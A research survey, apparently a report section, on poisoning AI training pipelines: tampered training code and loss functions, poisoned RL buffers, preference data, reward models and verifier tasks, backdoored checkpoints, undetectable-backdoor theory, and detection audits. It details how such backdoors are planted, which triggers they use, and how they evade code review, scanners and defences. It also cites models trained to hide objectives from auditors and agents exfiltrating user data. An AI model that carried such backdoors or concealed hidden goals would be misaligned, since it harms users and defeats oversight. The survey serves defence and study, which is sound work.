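The DeepSpeed optimizer bug altered training accidentally. In code poisoning, an attacker changes the training code to choose what the model learns. As early as 2017, Song and colleagues altered training code so that the finished image classifier would reveal some of its training pictures, as *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) recounts. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) later used altered training code to plant backdoors.

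### An attacker who never sees the model

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's threat model, the attacker changes only the code that computes the loss. The attacker knows the general task, the kind of data and the likely types of model, but cannot see the training data, watch the training run or obtain the finished model. The researchers call this a blind attack. Someone who slipped a change into a public library for strangers to install would be in much the same position.

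The altered code also trains the model to give the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a chosen feature. This second goal conflicts with the user's own. The right balance between them depends on data and a model that the attacker never sees, so the code has to find it automatically during training. In the table, "backdoor success" is how often the model gave the attacker's answer when the feature was present.

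| Ordinary task | Effect of the backdoor | Ordinary accuracy, clean and altered | Backdoor success, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | One fixed wrong label | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One fixed wrong label | 69.1%, 68.7–69.1% | 0%, 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | The sum or product of the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1–10%, 95% |
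| Counting faces | The identity of four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Rating film reviews | Always positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

Accuracy on the ordinary tasks never fell by more than 0.4 points, so a developer who checked only the usual test scores would have had no reason to investigate. The DeepSpeed bug, by comparison, lowered scores by more than five points. The backdoor was least reliable in the face-counting model, where the hidden task was much harder than the ordinary one.

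The film-review test is the closest of the five to alignment training. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model with 82 million parameters, using a modified copy of Transformers, the library TRL is built on. The feature that activated the backdoor could occur in ordinary reviews, so nobody had to tamper with a review to trigger it. But the model only sorted reviews into positive and negative, a far simpler task than writing an answer.

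### What the user might notice

The altered code does extra calculations, so training takes longer and needs more memory, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show for the film-review model. A lighter version of their change reduced the overhead considerably and left ordinary accuracy between 90.4% and 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% for clean code. They doubt that most users would notice the slowdown, since speed also depends on hardware and batch size. A company that trained similar models on the same machines every week would be more likely to notice it.

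The libraries' own tests would not have caught the tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories of the time, fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai, checked the shape of the loss but not its value, so they would pass whether the loss was 1.1 or 1.5. Exact values are hard to test because results on GPUs vary slightly from run to run. Jiang and colleagues found that Transformers still had tests that checked only the loss's shape in 2024.

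The researchers also tried three published defences on an object-recognition model. One searches for a small change to the input that flips the model's answer, another examines which part of an image the model relies on, and the third limits the influence of unusual training examples. Each failed against code written to evade it, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.9 points. The paper's claim that a blind attack "can evade any known defense" goes further than this evidence, because the paper lists 18 defences in three families and tests only one from each, always on images.

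Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss two other defences. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a small change to an input cannot change the model's answer. It would not stop the film-review backdoor, because the feature that triggers it is an ordinary part of the text. Their own proposal uses the computational graph, the record of calculation steps from which PyTorch computes the gradients. An expert would check and sign the correct graph, and the training program would compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step. A second training goal adds calculations to the graph, so the comparison would expose it as long as the attacker had changed only the loss code and could not replace the signed graph.

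This check would cover less of alignment training. In GRPO the reward is computed before it enters the loss, so a wrong reward would leave the graph unchanged. The DeepSpeed bug would also have passed the check, because the software lost the gradients after calculating them correctly. An expert would also have to approve a new graph whenever a library changed its loss, and libraries do this often.

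Other researchers have tampered with different parts of the training software. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier backdoors in code that selects training examples, code that varies them, and compilers that translate models for particular hardware. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) tampered with dropout, a common step that switches off random parts of a network during training. An attacker who controls which parts are switched off can stop a model from learning or ruin its accuracy on targeted categories, although each individual choice looks legitimate.

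Chen and Pattabiraman altered both the loss and the structure of the model so that an outsider could later tell whose data was in the training set. Across five datasets and 13 types of model, the attack identified more than 99% of the training examples on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and standard privacy audits did not reveal the leak. These models were again classifiers, but the results suggest that a blind change does not have to be tailored to a particular model.

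### Altered components in reinforcement learning

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, used the SLSA provenance framework to map where an attacker could interfere with a game-playing reinforcement learning agent, from the public source code through shared components to the packaged model. They assumed that the attacker controlled only one component, the rollout buffer, whereas most earlier attacks on such agents assumed control of the training program. The rollout buffer stores the agent's observations, actions and rewards until the next update. Alignment training has an equivalent, because the library has to hold the policy's answers and their rewards until it updates the weights.

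They tested the altered buffer on six Atari games, with 150 episodes of play for the evaluation.

| Game | Ordinary score, relative to a clean agent | Score lost when the backdoor was active | How often the agent took the attacker's chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% |
| Qbert | 90% | 71% | 31% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% |
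| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% |

In half of the games, the backdoor disrupted the agent's play much more reliably than it controlled the agent's actions. In Space Invaders, the agent lost over three-quarters of its score but took the attacker's chosen action less than a quarter of the time. TrojDRL, an older attack that requires access to the whole training program, had success rates of 27% to 33% in the same three games, so the attacker's limited access does not explain the poor control. An attacker who wanted a language model to behave in one specific way would need control, and disruption alone would probably draw attention.

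The attack was also easier to detect than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. The Seaquest agent lost about a quarter of its ordinary score, and a developer with a clean agent for comparison should notice the drop.

Vyas and colleagues describe the altered buffer as robust against every defence that retrains or fine-tunes the agent, because training with the same component would plant the backdoor again. They did not run these defences against the buffer, and their argument assumes that the defender keeps using the compromised library. A team that retrained with different software would avoid the problem. Vyas and colleagues did test two defences, SHINE and BIRD, against a separate attack that edits the weights of a finished agent rather than the training code. Neither defence restored normal play in any of the three games they tried.

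Developers often train game-playing agents against downloaded opponents. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a malicious opponent and leaves the training code unchanged. The malicious opponent sees only what any player sees and makes only legal moves, but it lets the agent win after the agent responds to a signal in the way the attacker wants. The agent learns to repeat that response.

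Liu and colleagues tested this on the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround, with two learning algorithms and two types of network. With about 3% of the training data affected, the agent responded to the signal between 31% and 91% of the time. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because they are better at connecting an action with a later reward. In the worst case, a Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent used the signal heavily.

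The researchers call the attack stealthy because the training curves stayed within a plausible range. But in one set of Pong runs, the agent's score against an ordinary opponent fell from 18.9 without the attack to 15.3 with 3% of the data affected and 12.2 with 5%. As a defence, they trained an affected Surround agent for another 128,000 steps against normal players, which lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

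The malicious opponent has to track its own rewards and switch between behaviours, which is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. A developer who accepted only files of weights would therefore be safe from this version of the attack. In alignment training, the opponent's closest counterpart is a downloaded reward model, which also shapes the policy throughout training without access to the library.

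### The closest tests on language models

There appears to be no public experiment with tampered code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl or any other alignment training library. The closest is a study of supervised fine-tuning, *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, in which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tampered with the custom code that comes with some downloaded models. Such code is rare on Hugging Face as a whole, but they found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models there required it.

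In the threat model, the victim controls the training scripts, the data and the framework, and trains without an internet connection. The tampered code makes the model memorise secrets in the training data, such as access keys, which the attacker later retrieves by querying the deployed model. The researchers mixed artificial secrets into training data for programming, medical questions and email summaries, where they made up 0.37% of the text.

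On Llama 3.2 3B, the attacker recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets, and ordinary performance fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. On three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the attacker recovered at least 98.8%, and the effect on ordinary performance ranged from a 6.0% drop to a 1.8% gain. Training took 13.8% longer. The training loss the victim saw stayed close to that of a clean run, so the victim would have had little warning from the loss curve. With nearly twice as many secrets, recovery fell to 67% on the 3B model and 85% on the 8B model.

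One defence, differential privacy, limits how much a model can learn from any single example. It reduced recovery to zero but also removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues warn that hostile code running in the same program could switch it off.

This gives much stronger evidence than the film-review test did that a blind change to code can control something a modern language model learns. The change worked on four models, three tasks and several kinds of fine-tuning. An attacker inside the training library would have at least as much access to the calculations as one who controls only the model's code.

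Memorising a short string is still a narrow goal, and success is easy to check. Nobody has shown that tampered library code can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, or change its values in some other broad way, while its usual scores stay the same. The attack also assumes that the victim deploys the model directly after fine-tuning. In alignment training, preference training or reinforcement learning would normally follow, and might weaken what the model had memorised.

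Dictating a model's behaviour through the reward alone is harder in reinforcement learning than dictating it in supervised training. Altered code in supervised training can give the model the exact answer to learn, whereas a reward can only strengthen answers the policy already gives at least occasionally. However, a slowdown would be harder to spot in reinforcement learning. If generating answers takes 90% of the training time and the tampered code slows only the rest, the 13.8% overhead from Li and colleagues' test would lengthen the whole run by about 1.4%.

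Other recent studies of language models examine attacks through different entry points. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers corrupted training data, base models and environments for AI agents, and finds that compromised agents do their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks on GRPO when several parties share the training.

### Whether a reviewer would see the change

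Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that inspecting the source code can reveal backdoors like theirs, and they urge developers to review every commit carefully. This is an advantage over corrupted weights, but only if someone reads the code and recognises the problem. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted using outside code without inspecting it. They also argue that a loss function is a good place to hide malicious code, because researchers customise loss functions so often that an odd-looking one doesn't seem unusual.

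Two small experiments tested whether people can recognise tampered code when it is shown to them. Both used the code that defines a model's structure, which is shorter and more self-contained than a training library. Langford and colleagues told 11 students that the definitions might contain backdoors and gave them two minutes to review each one. The students found the backdoor in 37% of the definitions that had one. They also suspected 40% of the clean definitions, so a warning from one of them would have been weak evidence of a backdoor.

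The results were worse in a later study with larger models. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 practitioners, most of them doctoral students, a clean and a tampered version of the code for two models that process images and text. The tampering affected 1% to 1.5% of each file. The participants did not know about the backdoors during the first 15 minutes, and none raised a security concern. Eight of the 14 preferred the tampered version for the first model, and ten preferred it for the second. After a warning, the participants had five more minutes, and one person found one of the two backdoors.

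Both teams say that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions. Participants also had much less time than a careful maintainer would take, and they had to search whole files, whereas a maintainer reviewing a commit sees the changed lines marked and can ask the contributor what they are for. In other ways the task was easier than in practice, because the researchers had already picked out the right files and eventually told everyone what to look for. Real reviewers may not look closely, if at all, and some of the accepted changes that Pan examined had no comments from anyone except the proposer.

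Automated review has had mixed results. Langford and colleagues report that language models were better than people at finding the backdoors in their study. Li and colleagues ran four standard code scanners on their tampered project, and none raised an alert. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to audit the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol ten times. Neither model found the attack in any audit, and both described the code as unconventional engineering or data maintenance. Stronger models have come out since, and a more specific question might have produced a better answer. Li and colleagues accept that a person could still find the attack by tracing how data moves through the code. They recommend monitoring the gradients and the size of the updates in each layer, which few developers do now.

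## Experiments with tampered reward models and feedback

Code poisoning changes what a training library calculates. An attacker can also leave the library alone and tamper with the reward model or the human feedback used to train it. The library then works as its developers intended, but it trains the policy to raise a faulty score. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates answers that praise a certain company, training rewards the policy for praising that company.

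A short calculation shows how far a small fault can go. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. The ideal policy for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting model's probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's answers praise the company, and a tampered reward model adds 0.5 to the score of each one. If all other scores are equal, the ideal policy praises the company in 13% of its answers when β is 0.1 and in 96% when β is 0.05. Real training usually stops short of the ideal policy, so the effect would normally be smaller. The formula also limits the attacker, because an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability, however high the reward model would score it.

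### Poisoned data, poisoned reward models and edited weights

Three attacks give the attacker different powers, but papers often treat them as one. In the most studied of these, the attacker poisons preference data by changing some of the comparisons between answers, as a dishonest annotator or the owner of a public dataset could. The victim then trains a reward model on that data, and often trains the policy on the same prompts.

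An attacker could train a reward model on poisoned data and publish the model for others to download. This attacker can poison as much of the data as they like but can't control the victim's prompts or starting model. An attacker could also edit the weights of an existing reward model directly, without any training data.

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model supplied by an attacker, who had trained it on film reviews and poisoned 10% of the data. GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) then learned from it to give the attacker's answer 98% of the time when a chosen feature was present. Its ordinary accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 93.8% after clean training. But the model only had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The feature also appeared in the prompts during reinforcement learning, which someone who only publishes a reward model could not normally arrange.

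*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a category called weight poisoning, but the researchers simulate it by giving the attacker full control of the training data. Corrupting their seven-billion-parameter model raised the attacker's average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of five. The model grades the answers of finished models, however, and the researchers did not train a policy against it.

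A non-exhaustive search of the research literature found no experiments that directly edited a reward model's weights and then trained a policy against it, though some may exist. Direct edits can change which responses a reward model scores higher. *HARVE* (2026) uses them to make reward models harder to exploit. Because those edits are repairs, they give little evidence of how well the effects of a hostile edit would carry over to a policy.

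A tampered training library can also corrupt preference data that was sound when it arrived. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a library that detects comparisons on a topic the attacker targets and reverses their labels before training the reward model. In their test, where the user wanted to reduce hate speech, reversing every relevant label lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1% and another from 66.7% to 63.4%. They report that the attack steered the language models towards undesirable behaviour on the targeted topic.

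This study is only a partial exception to the lack of experiments on tampered alignment libraries, because its library alters the user's data but leaves the loss calculation unchanged. A user who compared the labels given to the library with those it used for training would see the difference.

### From the reward model to the policy

The best-known measurements come from Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They considered a dishonest annotator who wants the finished model to obey harmful requests whenever a chosen feature is present. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers.

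The reward model was easy to corrupt. After clean training, the smaller one agreed with the human judges 73% of the time. When the feature was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 210) reduced agreement to 43%. Poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%, so the reward model usually preferred the more harmful answer.

The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that was enough to mislead the reward model. A 3% share was enough if the policy went through the training prompts twice, but the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, but the backdoor then had limited effect on other topics.

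Rando and Tramèr expected this difficulty, because an attacker who poisons feedback cannot choose the answers the policy learns from. Once the policy had learned the backdoor, reinforcement learning generalized it to prompts and topics that had not appeared in training, while supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not.

The researchers also assumed that developers would use the same prompts for the reward model and the policy, so the attacker's feature was present during both stages. A victim who downloads a reward model supplies their own prompts to train the policy. If the feature never appears in those prompts, the policy cannot learn to respond to it, and the backdoor stays in the reward model. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a hidden preference that applies to every prompt.

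In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that the reward model would favour longer answers, which cost users more when a service charges by length. They then trained a policy based on LLaMA 7B. It gave longer answers than a cleanly trained model in 73% of comparisons, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%.

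In another test, the same method raised the share of the policy's answers with exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%, a change anyone reading a few answers would notice. Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the entire dataset, which an ordinary annotator would not have. Randomly choosing the same number of suitable labels to reverse had a weaker effect on length and produced more harmful answers.

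*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack meant to make a model mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added poisoned comparisons amounting to 1% of one public dataset and 4.6% of another, and trained a reward model with three billion parameters. They also added the planted answers to the supervised fine-tuning data for the policy, which had 11 billion parameters. In each of three further rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest.

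The experiments covered 24 combinations of six subjects, two kinds of opinion (favourable and unfavourable) and two datasets. In 18 of them, the planted opinion became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of the top-scoring answers. In ten, it appeared in at least 95%, even though many of the prompts had nothing to do with the subject. In five of the other six, it appeared in 3% of answers or fewer. Favourable opinions were easier to plant than unfavourable ones.

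The attack always worked if the policy already expressed the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a clean policy to mention the subject about that often. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the formula above, in which the starting model's probability matters as much as the reward. A tampered reward model would therefore be better at strengthening a common behavior than at teaching a rare one.

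More recent work suggests that Rando and Tramèr's 5% is not a fixed threshold. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) mostly study direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. With 1% of the data poisoned, their method made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful answers to 69% of violent requests that contained a feature from the poisoned data. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward model on two smaller models, again with 1% of the data poisoned. The harmful share was 60% for Gemma 2B and 63% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with about 22% for ordinary inputs.

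Rando and Tramèr's kind of attack reached 62% on both of these models in the same test, again with 1% poisoning. The measures differ, however. Rando and Tramèr averaged a harmlessness score over many kinds of harmful prompt, whereas Dutta and colleagues counted only harmful answers to violent requests. In the earlier experiments, a narrow target had already needed less poisoned data. It is safest to assume that the share of poisoned data needed depends heavily on the target and the set-up, and a developer should not treat any share below 5% as harmless.

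These studies give some evidence that one corrupted reward model can affect different policies. Rando and Tramèr trained all their policies against seven-billion-parameter reward models and corrupted policies of both sizes. But these policies came from one model family and shared their data, prompts and training code. No study here tested the case that matters most for a shared download, in which several organisations use their own models and data but train against the same tampered reward model.

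### Rewards from automatic checkers

Using an automatic checker instead of a reward model avoids the risk of downloading a corrupted reward model, but the training tasks can still be corrupt. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used verl to train models in mathematics, science and programming and left the checkers unaltered. They added 200 poisoned tasks to between 8,000 and 13,000 ordinary ones, about 2% of the total. In the poisoned tasks, a policy that refused a harmful request lost the reward for solving the problem.

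The results for mathematics show how little the poisoning affected ordinary performance. "Harmful answers" refers to harmful requests with the attacker's feature present.

| Model | Harmful answers, clean and poisoned training | Mathematics score, clean and poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5%, 74.4% | 62.1, 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6%, 67.1% | 64.7, 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2%, 64.3% | 68.5, 68.1 |
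| Mistral 7B | 25.7%, 73.2% | 21.3, 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7%, 75.7% | 37.9, 38.1 |

Across five models and three subjects, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of about 54 percentage points. The paper's summary gives an average of 73%, which is too high to be the rise in percentage points but is close to the final share of harmful answers in several tests. Safety scores without the feature barely changed.

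The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the data. Guo and colleagues found that 200 poisoned tasks had a similar effect in training sets of different sizes, so using more data would not necessarily protect a large organisation. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect, while reinforcement learning with a reward model was the hardest to corrupt of the methods they compared. This supports Rando and Tramèr's finding that the reward model and the policy are not equally easy to corrupt.

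The attack has practical weaknesses. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit is easier to detect than a short phrase. They have used it only to make the model comply with harmful requests, not to produce other behaviour. A simple checker also cannot replace a reward model in all of alignment training, because no short program can reliably judge whether an answer is honest, tactful or appropriately cautious.

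### Starting models that are already corrupt

Training can also start from an altered checkpoint. Evidence from AI agents suggests that a backdoor in the checkpoint often survives later training on clean data. *Malice in Agentland* tested agents that use software tools and agents that browse websites. The backdoor made them send private user information to an outside server.

Backdoored tool-using agents, built on models with three and seven billion parameters, were fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. In the web agents, it still worked every time after fine-tuning on a clean version of the dataset that had carried the poison. The agents also became better at their ordinary tasks, at least at first.

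These starting models had been trained on data with a high share of poisoned examples, 50% for the tool-using agents and 25% for the web agents. A backdoor planted with fewer examples might have faded. The same paper's test of reinforcement learning is more persuasive because it began with a model whose training data was only 5% poisoned. Three passes through 200 clean tasks raised ordinary task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the attacker's feature was absent, so nothing in the training discouraged the hidden behaviour.

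*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents with four and nine billion parameters. Planting the backdoor lowered their scores on ordinary tasks, which might have warned a developer, but clean reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost performance without weakening the backdoor. After this training, the larger model outscored its clean counterpart on one benchmark of command-line tasks, 57.8% to 51.3%, when the researchers excluded attempts that ran out of time.

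These results make it less likely that later reinforcement learning would have erased the secrets that Li and colleagues' tampered code made models memorise. However, the agent experiments all concern specific actions tied to a specific feature. A general weakening of a model's refusals would appear on ordinary prompts, where clean safety training could correct it.

### What limits the spread

The drift penalty is the most common safeguard, because many alignment runs already include it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) summarises experiments in which true quality fell predictably as training on an imperfect reward moved a policy away from its starting model. Keeping the policy close to that model therefore limits the damage. But Rando and Tramèr trained with a drift penalty, as did Wang and colleagues, and the attacks still worked in both cases.

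Average drift may also look normal while a backdoor is forming. If the attacker's feature appears in 1% of prompts, and drift on those prompts is higher by 10, the overall average rises by only 0.1. A stronger penalty would limit the backdoor further, but it would also limit useful learning.

Averaging the scores of several reward models should dilute a fault in one of them. In the earlier example, with β at 0.05, a bonus of 0.5 from a single tampered reward model raised the share of answers praising the company from 0.1% to 96%. If the developer averaged its score with those of two sound reward models, the bonus would shrink to about 0.17 and the share would be about 3%. This assumes that the sound models do not favour the company and that all three score on the same scale.

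None of the poisoning studies here tested such a combination during policy training. In the closest experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned policy's answers. The reward model selected few of the planted answers until they made up most of the policy's output. The researchers did not train the policy further on the selected answers, so their results don't show whether doing so would remove the poisoning.

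Using several reward models offers little protection if they were all trained on the same poisoned dataset. Comparing their scores could reveal a fault that only one of them has, but disagreement alone would be weak evidence of tampering. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* notes that even reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Merging the weights of several models is a related method. Tong and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of their attack on judge models to nearly 0%. In the *GREAT* experiments, merging was the strongest of six defences but only reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 53% on a language model with one billion parameters, so developers cannot assume that it will remove every backdoor.

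Fresh preference data helps if it comes from a source the attacker does not control. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend separate sources for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning, since their attack depended on corrupting both. Some developers also update the reward model repeatedly with new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Human judges could then mark down a general bias, such as constant praise for one company, but they would be unlikely to correct a backdoor that never appeared in the answers they saw.

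*Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that training on human preferences can strengthen unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand or spreading political propaganda, even when nobody has poisoned the data. Cleaning an existing dataset is not a reliable alternative to collecting new data. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, expecting reversed labels to be among them. Their policy still gave longer answers in 65% of comparisons, down from 73%, and its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

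In the experiments with poisoned feedback, ordinary tests of the reward model gave almost no sign that the feedback had been poisoned. The table shows how often each reward model chose correctly on ordinary data.

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 10% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B model | 5% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
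| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, first dataset | 1% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, second dataset | 4.6% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Entezami and Naseh, weaker reward model | All labels on the target topic | 65.7% | 59.1% |

The tampered library, which reversed every relevant label, caused the largest fall in accuracy, to 59.1%. A user with only the faulty reward model would still have had trouble recognising that figure as a problem, because human preferences are hard to predict. Rando and Tramèr describe their own clean result of 73% as very strong for its dataset. A developer could make a more useful comparison by training a second reward model on the same data with different software, but someone who downloads a finished reward model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

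## Whether tests of the finished model would reveal the corruption

If developers could reliably recognise a corrupted model, one test before release would cover compromised packages, malicious commits and altered checkpoints, and they would have less need to know where the training code came from. Theorists have proved that no practical test can reliably detect corruption in certain simple kinds of model. For language models the evidence comes from experiments, in which detectors have found some backdoors very reliably and missed others.

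### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The classifier still passes every test the bank runs.

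Their first proof applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The altered classifier checks each input for a hidden cryptographic signature and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. The guarantee does not hold against someone who can examine the model's weights, as the developer of a language model can.

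The second proof holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer that starts from random numbers. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type, detecting the backdoor would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy numbers. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a fast solution would also solve the lattice problems behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other type makes a similar assumption about a different problem, planted clique. A compromised training library could attack in much the same way, by supplying tampered random numbers and changing nothing else.

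In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the idea to some networks with many layers, provided the first layer is a fixed block of random numbers. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can fool the classifier more effectively than the attacker can. Other theorists have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider these far from practical, because the method needs a way of scrambling programs that takes a very large amount of computation, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs.

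### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, and a backdoored model is right everywhere except at 7, where it outputs 0. To get the answer for 7, the developer picks a random number, say 5, and runs the model on 12 (7 + 5) and on 5. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 36 − 15 = 21, the correct answer. The attacker cannot predict which inputs the developer will use, and repeating the process with other random numbers corrects occasional errors.

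This works only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. The 2024 proofs cover answers close to linear functions, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as small decision trees. Good answers to ordinary prompts have no known structure of this kind, so nobody can calculate the right reply to a medical question from the replies to two random questions.

More recently, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that when an attacker plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that activates it. The attacker's training procedure must have learned the rule from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the backdoored models followed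 a learnable secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. With a rule taken from a cryptographic problem, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

Kaneko's defender starts with examples that activate the backdoor, but a developer with an apparently normal model has no such examples. An existing search method could supply good enough examples for simple rules but often failed for the most complex ones. The proof also does not cover backdoors introduced through the randomness of training or direct changes to the weights, and a compromised library could use either route.

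This theory doesn't settle whether tests would reveal a backdoor in a large language model. The practical constructions depend on a layer of random numbers, whereas alignment training adjusts the weights of a pretrained model, which already contain a lot of learned structure. The proofs rule out a detector that works on every model, but they don't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a model such as Llama or Qwen.

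### Broad damage and narrow backdoors

Ordinary evaluations are best at finding damage that affects many prompts. The DeepSpeed optimizer bug, for example, was obvious from benchmark scores once somebody had a correct run for comparison. A model that had lost most of its safety training would fail a standard test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

Backdoors can cause broad side effects too. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and clean versions of them. The backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores, a difference that could easily be noise. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. Some models were meant to obey harmful requests only when a trigger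 (the feature that activates a backdoor) was present, but they also obeyed 23% to 45% of those requests without it. A normal safety test would have given a developer good reason not to release those models.

A backdoor without such side effects is much harder to find, because the test prompts have to include the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Letting the model write freely is not much better. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 free samples touched on the topic that activated one of the backdoors. Ordinary scores also did not reveal the backdoors in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments or in *Malice in Agentland*, because the tests did not include the triggers.

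More safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made them look safer than they were.

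### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors can also investigate a model freely and follow up anything odd. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise, three of four teams found the hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. This is encouraging, but one model is too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

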